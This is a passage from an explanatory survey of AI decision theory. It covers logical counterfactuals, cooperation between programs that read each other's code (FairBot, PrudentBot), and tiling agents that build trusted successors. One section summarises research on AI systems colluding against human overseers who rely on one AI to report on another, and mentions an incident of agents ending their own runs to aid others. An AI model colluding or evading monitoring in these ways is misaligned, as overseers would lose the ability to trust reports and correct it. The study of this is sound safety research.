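4. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".
5. To say that PA does not prove this implication is to say that PA remains consistent when one adds the assumption that A() = 1 and U() is not 0. But PA with that assumption is T, so T has proved its own consistency.
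6. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the added assumption, which means that PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite implication, that action 1 leads to something other than 0. Such a proof would rule out the case in which PA is inconsistent and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0, which PA cannot do. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would really get 0 and, by a similar argument, PA would really be inconsistent.

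Eisenstat also limited the length of the agent's proof search. PA then proves both that action 1 leads to 0 and that it leads to 10. The length of the first proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit, while the second proof must be longer than the limit. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong consequence even when both have proofs.

Eisenstat located the fault in step 2, which argues backwards from the agent's action to the success of its search. The search causes the action, so what the search found should stay fixed when we imagine a different action. Pearl's method prevents such backward steps by cutting the links between an action and its causes. Eisenstat concluded that logic does not yet have a good equivalent.

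*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a second version of the conjecture, which uses a "distance" between a set of axioms and a statement, and notes that Eisenstat refuted it too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, so that an agent has definite degrees of belief about impossible worlds. These degrees of belief, called "valuations", generalise ordinary probabilities. The construction makes the original idea precise, but it doesn't remove the backward step from Eisenstat's short proof.

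### Conditioning on unlikely actions

A logical inductor gives probabilities to sentences such as "I take the $10" and "I get $10", so an agent could evaluate each action by the conditional probability of a payoff given that action. This works while the agent is unsure what it will do. Once it has nearly worked out its choice, the other actions have almost no probability, and the payoff probabilities conditional on them may be arbitrary.

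Random exploration keeps the probability of each action from becoming negligible, but it gives misleading results if a predictor can't predict when the agent will explore. In a refinement called early exploration, an early stage of the inductor decides when to explore. A predictor with limited computing power can run that stage too and predict the exploratory actions. But later stages of the inductor can also compute whether the agent is about to explore, so they can predict its action and again assign negligible probability to the others. The agent could ignore these later predictions and condition on its early beliefs, which would give it well-defined but less informed answers.

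Some researchers regard exploration in a one-off decision as a hack. A gambler who tries several slot machines learns something useful for later rounds, but when an agent faces a choice only once, exploration just ensures that probabilities conditional on each action are defined.

Early beliefs often give sensible answers. One example is the claim "if the millionth digit of pi were 3, then that digit plus 1 would be 4". A reasoner can get from the condition to the conclusion in one step, but needs a long calculation to find out whether the condition is false. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that logical inductors run for a short time can get such cases right because the condition is "closer" to the conclusion than to the axioms. The proposal remains unfinished because its author could not find a definition that gave a unique answer. It would also help little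 when the agent can work out its own choice as easily as the consequences of that choice.

### Counterfactuals that an agent learns

Eisenstat came to think that the search for the correct logical counterfactuals was misguided. The axioms of probability constrain how a person's beliefs fit together, but not what that person should believe about the weather. He treated counterfactual beliefs in the same way. They can be almost anything, provided that what the agent expects from the action it takes matches what then happens.

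An agent of this kind can cross the troll's bridge. Even if it proved that crossing leads to −10, it could still believe that it would get 10 if it crossed, and would cross for that reason. The Löbian argument therefore fails, because it depends on the agent being unable to cross for a good reason once it has that proof.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that this gives the agent too much freedom. If its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets that it accepts and that together are sure to lose money. Eisenstat was eventually persuaded by this argument. Demski also doubts that such an agent could learn from experience in a repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one when a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let p be the probability that the agent takes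 one box. It considers two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The contents do not depend on the choice | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| The contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

If p is ½, the first hypothesis gives values of 5 and 6. The agent then takes one box and gets 10, as the second hypothesis predicted. But given that result, the first hypothesis implies that the large box was full and taking both would have paid 11. The agent can never test this, because it did not take both, so the better hypothesis gains no lasting advantage.

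Demski would instead have the agent learn from bets about an action that are void unless it takes that action. Only predictions about the action it takes would then count, and the second hypothesis would win. He wants the resulting counterfactuals to agree with conditional probabilities in practice, but does not want a rule that forces them to agree in every imaginable case. At the bridge, the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. If it supposes that it has proved crossing to be bad, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at 10. It would then still cross, so the Löbian proof fails and the two expectations never actually differ.

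The troll could punish agents whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that the problem would then be impossible for every agent, since an agent that relies only on conditional probabilities doesn't cross either.

In 2021 he thought the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics, but he had not constructed such an agent. The void bets would have to be unaffected by a proof that crossing is bad. Conditional probabilities as usually defined cannot meet this requirement, because a proof that crossing never goes well makes the probability of "cross and go well" zero.

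Demski also left open how the agent would handle a problem now called XOR blackmail. In the version by Soares and Fallenstein, an AI investor assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. He writes to the AI only if there is no scandal and it will pay him $100 million, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. The letter asks for the money and explains all this. Once the AI has the letter, paying implies that there is no scandal and that it loses $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and that it loses $150 million. An agent that uses conditional probabilities therefore pays, although paying cannot prevent a scandal. Agents that would pay lose about $100.2 million on average, and agents that would refuse lose $0.6 million. If Demski's agent learns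 counterfactuals that match the conditional probabilities here, it will pay too.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, has explored the view that there are no correct logical counterfactuals, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not give. An agent can still work out what is certain to follow from each action and choose the action with the best guarantee, which is close to what proof-based agents already do. This works for the five-and-ten problem if the agent also uses something like the chicken rule, but Taylor accepts that Troll Bridge then causes trouble.

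Her alternative is policy-dependent source code. An agent that considers an action it will not take supposes that it has a different program that does take that action. No contradiction arises, because somebody could have written that program. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious argument relies on a proof that the agent's program takes the $5. An agent that imagines taking the $10 also imagines having another program, so the proof does not apply and the agent needs no chicken rule.

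Supposing a different program also changes the past, because the programmers must have written something else. Demski objected that the most likely world in which they did so might be very unlike the real one. For example, an agent might have learned over many rounds that the left path gives a reward of 10 and the right path 5. A program that went right after that experience might exist mainly in worlds where the right path sometimes gives 100, so the agent could go right for a reward that is not there. Taylor replied that it is stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser choosing the worse path than to imagine that the program is not a perfect optimiser, though she did not claim to have a finished theory. At the bridge, the result would depend on how the agent imagines the other program, since a troll might count a special exception for crossing as a dumb reason.

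Taylor has also modelled the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, in which an argument uses up its premises. For example, a coin can buy tea or coffee, but not both. The model can therefore include both options without a contradiction. The modeller still has to list the options and their outcomes.

### Counterpossibles in philosophy

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible condition a counterpossible. On the standard account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the worlds most similar to ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every counterpossible is trivially true. Many philosophers find this implausible. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture, widely believed to be false, that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It seems right that internet encryption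 would fail if P equalled NP, but not that the moon would vanish. The claim about encryption would still seem right after someone had proved that P does not equal NP.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) reviews three kinds of account that allow for the difference. One adds impossible worlds, in which mathematical or logical falsehoods are true, and ranks them alongside possible worlds by similarity to our own. Another extends causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts, much as Soares and Fallenstein did for algorithms. Kocurek favours the third, in which a person who supposes something impossible reinterprets the words that express it and then considers what would be true under the new interpretation.

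Like Schwarz, he argues that functional decision theory often doesn't need any of them, because an agent can suppose that it has a different algorithm. This is enough for people, who don't know exactly which algorithm they follow. But an AI that can read its own source code may be certain which function it computes, and it would have to suppose that this same function gave a different output.

Such an agent also needs probabilities for impossible suppositions. If it supposes both A and not-A, it seems to give each a probability of 1, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. Kocurek separates the agent's word "not", whose meaning can shift under the supposition, from the theorist's "not", which keeps its classical meaning. The rules of probability apply to the theorist's "not", so the agent can accept a contradiction in its own terms without breaking those rules.

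This shows that an agent can have coherent probabilities for impossible suppositions, but not which probabilities it should have. In each account, people use their own judgement to supply the ranking of worlds, the graph or the set of reasonable reinterpretations, which an agent would have to compute. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the $5 must decide whether it gets $10 or nothing in the closest impossible world where it takes the $10. A ranking that puts the world where it gets $10 closer gives the right answer, but whoever supplies that ranking has already solved the problem. Kocurek doubts that any one ranking or graph works in every case, and says that the reasonable reinterpretations depend on context. He suggests that AI systems might use ordinary machine learning to learn which rankings or graphs bring them the most utility in typical situations.

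## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In the five-and-ten and troll bridge problems, Löb's theorem yields a proof that makes an agent reject a good option. The same theorem can lead two programs to cooperate where standard game theory predicts they will defect.

The game is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same scores as before. The first number in each cell is the first player's score.

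| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always gains a player one point, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. Choosing a program is then itself a game. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

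### Cooperating only with a copy

The oldest cooperative solution, from the 1980s, is a program now known as CliqueBot. It constructs its own text by quining, then cooperates if the opponent's text is identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so neither player has a reason to switch.

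However, any difference in the text ends the cooperation. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an extra comment in the code is enough, and that a version in C++ would defect against a version in Python. The designer could add a list of approved opponents, but would then have to judge every opponent in advance.

A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that do this to each other never finish, as in matching pennies. Levine describes a remedy in which the program sometimes acts without simulating. For example, it could cooperate outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copy the move it sees in the simulation. Two such programs always cooperate, after a chain of about 20 runs on average. But DefectBot, a program that always defects, exploits such a program 5 per cent of the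 time.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch posed a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

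The two programs cooperate. Slepnev found the first proof. The following version also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if PA proves B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. Suppose that PA proves "A and B". It then proves A and B separately, so □A and □B.
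3. By step 1, both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of the programs, so PA can carry them out. It proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it proves that its opponent defects. When two CupodBots play each other, the same argument shows that PA proves that both defect, so both defect.

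FairBot also raises a difficulty for causal decision theory. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their moves at the same moment. Neither printed move can affect the other, so causal reasoning suggests that one program would gain by printing "defect". But no program can get 3 points from FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. The opponent affects FairBot's move through its code, which FairBot reads before either program prints anything.

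### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 points when it could safely have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

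PrudentBot therefore makes two checks. It cooperates with an opponent X only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates with DefectBot. In the scores below, the row program's score comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
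|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The second check needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent. By the same reasoning, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Two PrudentBots therefore pass each other's second check, and the first check leads them to cooperate by the same Löbian argument as for FairBot.

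PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind checks only what the opponent does to it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot then provably cooperates with the program, just as CooperateBot does, so the program cannot tell the two apart.

However, no program does best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues expect such opponents to be rare in practice, but they did not find a satisfactory definition of an optimal program.

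### Proof searches of limited length

FairBot defects when no proof exists, but no computer can check infinitely many proofs. A bounded FairBot searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. As in the five-and-ten problem, the limit leaves a gap in the Löbian argument, because the proof may be too long for the program to find.

Critch closed the gap with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two bounded FairBots with budget k cooperate", and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose that the proof system proves, for every k,

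if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

If f(k) outgrows E(c log k) for every constant c, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Here E(n) is a bound on the number of characters the system needs to verify, inside itself, that a proof of n characters exists.

The logarithm appears because one general argument covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down that number, and if the budget is a million characters, the number takes only 20 binary digits. The proof of cooperation therefore grows much more slowly than the budget and eventually fits inside it. For the bounded FairBot, f(k) is k. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a practical theorem prover, in which case k easily outgrows E(n) when n grows like log k.

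Critch also covers different programs with different budgets. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and its search limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough. Levine lists the size required for a specific proof system as an open problem.

### Machine-checked cooperation and collusion

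*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of bounded programs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months, but its correctness does not depend on trusting them, because Lean checks every step. A separate 2026 library by A. M. Berns covers the original programs, whose proof searches are unlimited.

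Duclaux and colleagues confirmed that two bounded FairBots cooperate when the budget k is large enough. Critch had assumed that the length needed to verify a proof is roughly proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that, in their own system, it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because (log k)¹⁶ eventually falls below k as k grows. But with base-2 logarithms, that happens only when k is above about 10³², so the result does not show that cooperation begins at a practical budget.

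They also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets a bounded CupodBot with the same budget, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about the two programs into another valid proof of the same length, so the programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which is impossible. So both searches fail, and FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

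Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its budget, that another program's equally long search will fail. This question is related to an unsolved problem about how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no short contradiction.

The same problem affects a bounded PrudentBot that uses one budget for both checks. It cooperates with itself and with the bounded FairBot if the necessary proofs fit within that budget, and otherwise defects against both. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters. They may still do so if the second check has a much larger budget.

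Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation mainly as a danger. Some proposed safety methods rely on one AI system to evaluate or report on another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against human overseers. As motivation, Duclaux and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

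A simulation modeled how collusion might spread in populations of eight programs, where programs that scored above average became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and the bounded FairBot survived in every one.

They then gave each program only probabilities for which program its opponent was. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed. In one test, programs cooperated only if there was at least an 80 per cent probability that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 per cent transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48 per cent. The threshold was 57 per cent when the information reflected similarities in the programs' code instead of their behaviour.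 Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

These figures assume that the proofs in the undecided pairings do not fit within the budget. If they do fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation when the code is readable, and partial transparency no longer has a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that people who design oversight should control what AI systems can learn about one another. They acknowledge that their toy programs differ greatly from language models.

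### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write programs for such games. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and still 84 per cent of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

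They then had agents running on the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. After each match, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code, but did not score substantially better than their opponents. Agents told to cooperate mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and imitated their opponents more than the other agents did.

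Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment does not test Löbian cooperation, because the programs did not search for proofs. Each match also lasted ten rounds, so a program could punish defection in a later round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents that could inspect each other did not settle on cooperation.

### Readable code and compatible proof systems

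FairBot's guarantee applies only to the code it reads. If an opponent can submit one program and run another, FairBot may prove that the submitted program cooperates and still lose to the one that runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model. With a neural network, even a reliable exchange might not be enough, because the other program would also have to prove something useful about the network's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on how networks work internally will help.

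The programs' proof systems must also be compatible, though they need not be the same. Two FairBots cooperate if both systems include everything provable in some common system that can carry out the Löbian argument. This holds even if the two systems contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

However, a false axiom makes a FairBot exploitable, for example by an opponent that cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA. The FairBot uses the false axiom to prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates. The opponent finds no contradiction, so it defects.

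Even honest programs with sound proof systems may lack a way to choose which outcome to aim for. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative result, but many games have several that the players rank differently. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems and give no method for resolving them.

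## Tiling agents: trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

FairBot only has to prove that its opponent will cooperate. An agent that builds its own replacement has to prove that whatever the new agent later decides to do will serve the goal, including decisions that nobody can foresee yet. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to a shape that repeats across a plane. An agent's properties tile if the agent would not choose to change them in itself or its successors, so that each generation repeats them. This matters for safety because a safeguard in the first version of an AI is of little use if that version would leave it out of the second.

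### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent agent has a goal G, such as "the laboratory never burns down". It takes an action only if it finds a PA proof of "if I take this action, then G". One of its possible actions is to build a successor with the same goal and the same rule.

G can be any goal the designers choose. The DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar explains in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) that work on such technical problems can mostly leave aside the question of what is morally right.

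The designers have a simple reason to trust the successor. It acts only on proofs, and PA proves only true statements, so whatever the successor does will meet the goal. The parent tries to give the same argument inside PA:

1. From the text of the successor's program, PA proves that the successor takes an action b only after finding a PA proof of "if the successor takes b, then G", or b → G for short.
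2. PA therefore proves that, whichever action b the successor takes, □(b → G).
3. To conclude that the goal is met, the parent also needs □(b → G) → (b → G). In words, if PA proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
4. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it needs this for every b.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only if it already proves b → G.
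6. The argument therefore works only if PA proves in advance that every action open to the successor leads to G, even setting fire to the laboratory.

PA does not prove this, so the parent cannot approve the successor. This is the Löbian obstacle. The successor may be safe, and anyone who trusts PA can see that it is, but the parent cannot turn that trust into a PA proof.

The obstacle also affects an agent that does not modify itself. The program it will run a second from now is also a successor, even if it is identical to the present one, and the agent may need to know that this successor will act well.

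### Trusting an agent without predicting it

The parent could avoid the obstacle by running the successor's program, seeing which action the successor takes and checking that action directly. It would then need step 3 for only one b, and it would have proved b → G itself. But the parent would gain little from building a successor if it could already work out everything that successor will do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required tiling results to allow for a successor whose actions the parent cannot predict. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that people could foresee what minds much smarter than their own would do. The parent has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses. Similarly, someone who writes a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, or she could play as well as it does, but she expects it to beat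 her because she knows it searches for winning moves. *Vingean Reflection*, a January 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, discusses how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

### A suggester, a verifier and a fallback

For most real goals, an agent can't prove that an action will succeed. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, used a more flexible design that compares expected utilities. Like the meliorizer in the five-and-ten problem, their agent has a fallback action, which might be to do nothing. The suggester, a clever component that the designers don't fully trust, can propose a different action with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A simple verifier checks the proof.

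If the proof system proves only true statements, this agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback. The designers can therefore let the suggester propose anything.

Suppose the suggester proposes a new agent with the same design and a fallback at least as good as the old one. It remains only to prove that the new agent will do at least as well as its own fallback. The designers' argument for the first agent would apply again, but it assumes that any action the system proves to be at least as good as the fallback really is. By Löb's theorem, the system could prove this assumption for every action only if it proved that no action is worse than the new fallback. A harmless fallback such as doing nothing would then have to be the worst possible policy.

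Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved the rewrite is useful. But it cannot prove that a new machine with the same proof system is reliable.

A Gödel machine also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. To do so, it would need an upper limit on how well it would do unchanged. But it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" in favour of any plan, and that plan might happen to be the best one.

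### Weaker systems and a number without a value

The simplest repair is to give each generation of agents a weaker proof system than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ consists of T₀ and axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. No system in this chain has an axiom about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem causes no problem. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆.

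However, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, this agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Its last successor uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way. Starting with a higher number only delays this. An agent that made one decision per second and used up one level per decision would run through a million levels in less than 12 days. Later agents could also prove less than earlier ones, though the usual reason for building a successor is to get a more capable agent.

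Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same system. The system contains an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number without specifying which. Its additional axioms are of the form

if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1),

where φ can be any statement about a number. Suppose that each agent takes an action only if it proves "this keeps the laboratory safe for the next κ steps". When the successor takes over one step later, it will act only on a proof that the laboratory stays safe for κ steps from then on. The axiom lets the parent conclude that it stays safe for κ − 1 of those steps. If the parent can also prove that building the successor is safe during the present step, that makes κ steps in total, as the rule requires. So the parent can approve a successor that uses exactly the same system.

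This does not lead to a contradiction, because the axiom lets the system conclude only φ(κ − 1) from a proof of φ(κ), not φ(κ) itself. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. This makes the axiom true for κ = 1, and so on for every ordinary number. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the laboratory will be safe forever.

This works only if the goal specifies a number of steps. For a goal that doesn't, such as "someone eventually finds a cure", the axiom gives only "κ = 0 or someone eventually finds a cure". The system cannot rule out κ = 0, so the parent cannot approve the successor.

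In 2013 Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., in which each theory proves that certain statements are true if the next theory proves them. The agent moves up the sequence instead of down, so it never runs out of levels. The method works for statements that something holds at every time, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", if a computer could check each time separately. If such a statement is false, a finite calculation can disprove it, so any theory that proved the statement would be inconsistent. Each theory therefore only needs to prove that the next one is consistent.

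An agent could use this sequence to pursue goals beyond avoiding disasters. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that adds up rewards over time, giving distant rewards so little weight that the total is finite. After any number of steps, the agent can calculate the most that the remaining rewards could add. This lets it rewrite the comparison between an action and the fallback as a statement of the permitted kind. But the method does not cover every goal, and they still described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

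### The button that is never pressed

A more direct approach would let the agent trust any successor that uses the same proof system. Suppose the agent's only goal is to press a certain button, at any time. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, the same program faces the same choice the next day. It presses by default and waits only if it has shown that waiting also leads to a press.

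1. On Monday the agent considers waiting.
2. The same program will run on Tuesday. It will either press the button or wait, and it will wait only if it has shown that it will press the button later.
3. The agent trusts the reasoning of its successor, so in both cases the button press will happen.
4. Waiting on Monday therefore meets the goal, and the agent waits.

On Tuesday the agent goes through the same steps and waits until Wednesday. It does this every day, so it never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox in 2013.

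A deadline would keep the agent from putting off the press forever. If it had to press by Wednesday, it would press on Wednesday because waiting any longer would fail, and its decision to wait on Monday and Tuesday would be correct. Without a deadline, each agent relies on the next one's reasoning, and none has an independent reason to expect a press. The argument also requires the agent to be indifferent to delay. If a press lost a tenth of its value each day, pressing on Tuesday would be worth less than pressing on Monday, and the agent could not conclude by this argument that waiting was just as good.

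For a proof-based agent, step 3 would require an axiom stating that everything the agent's own system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system with this axiom can prove anything, so a deadline would not reliably protect the agent. Fallenstein and Soares nevertheless think the informal argument reveals a wider problem, because it requires no formal proofs, only enough trust in the successor's reasoning.

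An agent that uses ordinary set theory has no such axiom. It can't complete step 3, so it presses the button on Monday. Fallenstein and Soares therefore say the Löbian obstacle is how set theory solves the procrastination paradox. Any repair has to give the agent enough trust in its successors to approve a good one, but not so much that it can put off its task forever.

Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way proved difficult even without formal proofs. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. They hoped to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

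### From proofs to expected value

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed the known obstacle to a probabilistic agent trusting its successors, but as Demski and colleagues note, he didn't show that any such agent tiles.

An agent that maximises expected utility can accept a successor that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it can give the successor a fixed routine worth 80 points or let it decide for itself, which is worth 100 points if it decides correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent thinks the successor will be right 90 per cent of the time, letting it decide has an expected value of 90 points, which is better than the fixed routine. A proof-based agent would have to rule out mistakes altogether. In the LessWrong discussion *seeking collaborators*, one participant gave up the Löbian approach because probabilistic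 results seemed strong enough and the probabilistic solutions looked much less suspicious.

A limited result covers agents that use a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns changing probabilities to mathematical sentences and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. The agent chooses between two actions on every turn, and a known formula gives the utility of any complete sequence of actions. Under certain conditions, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by handing its next few choices to another algorithm.

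The theorem covers only rival algorithms whose actions the agent can efficiently work out in advance. It does not cover rivals that use information about their surroundings or the inductor's probabilities. Because the agent can predict the rivals it is compared with, the result does not address most of what the Vingean principle was meant to capture.

The known formula is another restriction. It lets the agent calculate what it would have got for actions it did not take, which gives sensible answers in the five-and-ten and Troll Bridge problems. But the formula depends only on the actions, not on predictions of them, so in Newcomb's problem the agent would learn to take both boxes, like a causal decision theorist.

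The agent also trusts itself only over a fixed number of steps, because its probabilities approach the right values gradually and small doubts about each step add up over a long plan. Similarly, someone may be sure that they would reach a distant island if they kept swimming, yet stay on the beach because they doubt that they would keep going. If they gave themselves an independent 99.9 per cent chance of continuing after each stroke, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand strokes.

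### Three theorems about trust

*Understanding Trust*, from March 2025, proves tiling results for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two agents can be the same machine at different moments, or a person and an AI, with either one trusting the other. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not interfere with their attempts to correct it.

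All three theorems assume a fair environment, in which only an agent's behaviour affects its results, because no agent could tile in a world that rewarded it for changing itself. To state this assumption precisely, Demski and colleagues pair every self-modification with an action in which the agent only pretends to modify itself. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron could instead go through the same motions without changing anything. If it then acted as the rewired robot would have, nobody outside could tell the difference.

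Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy in one calculation. The theorem assumes that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and is therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already settled every later response, so the theorem involves no trust in a future decision.

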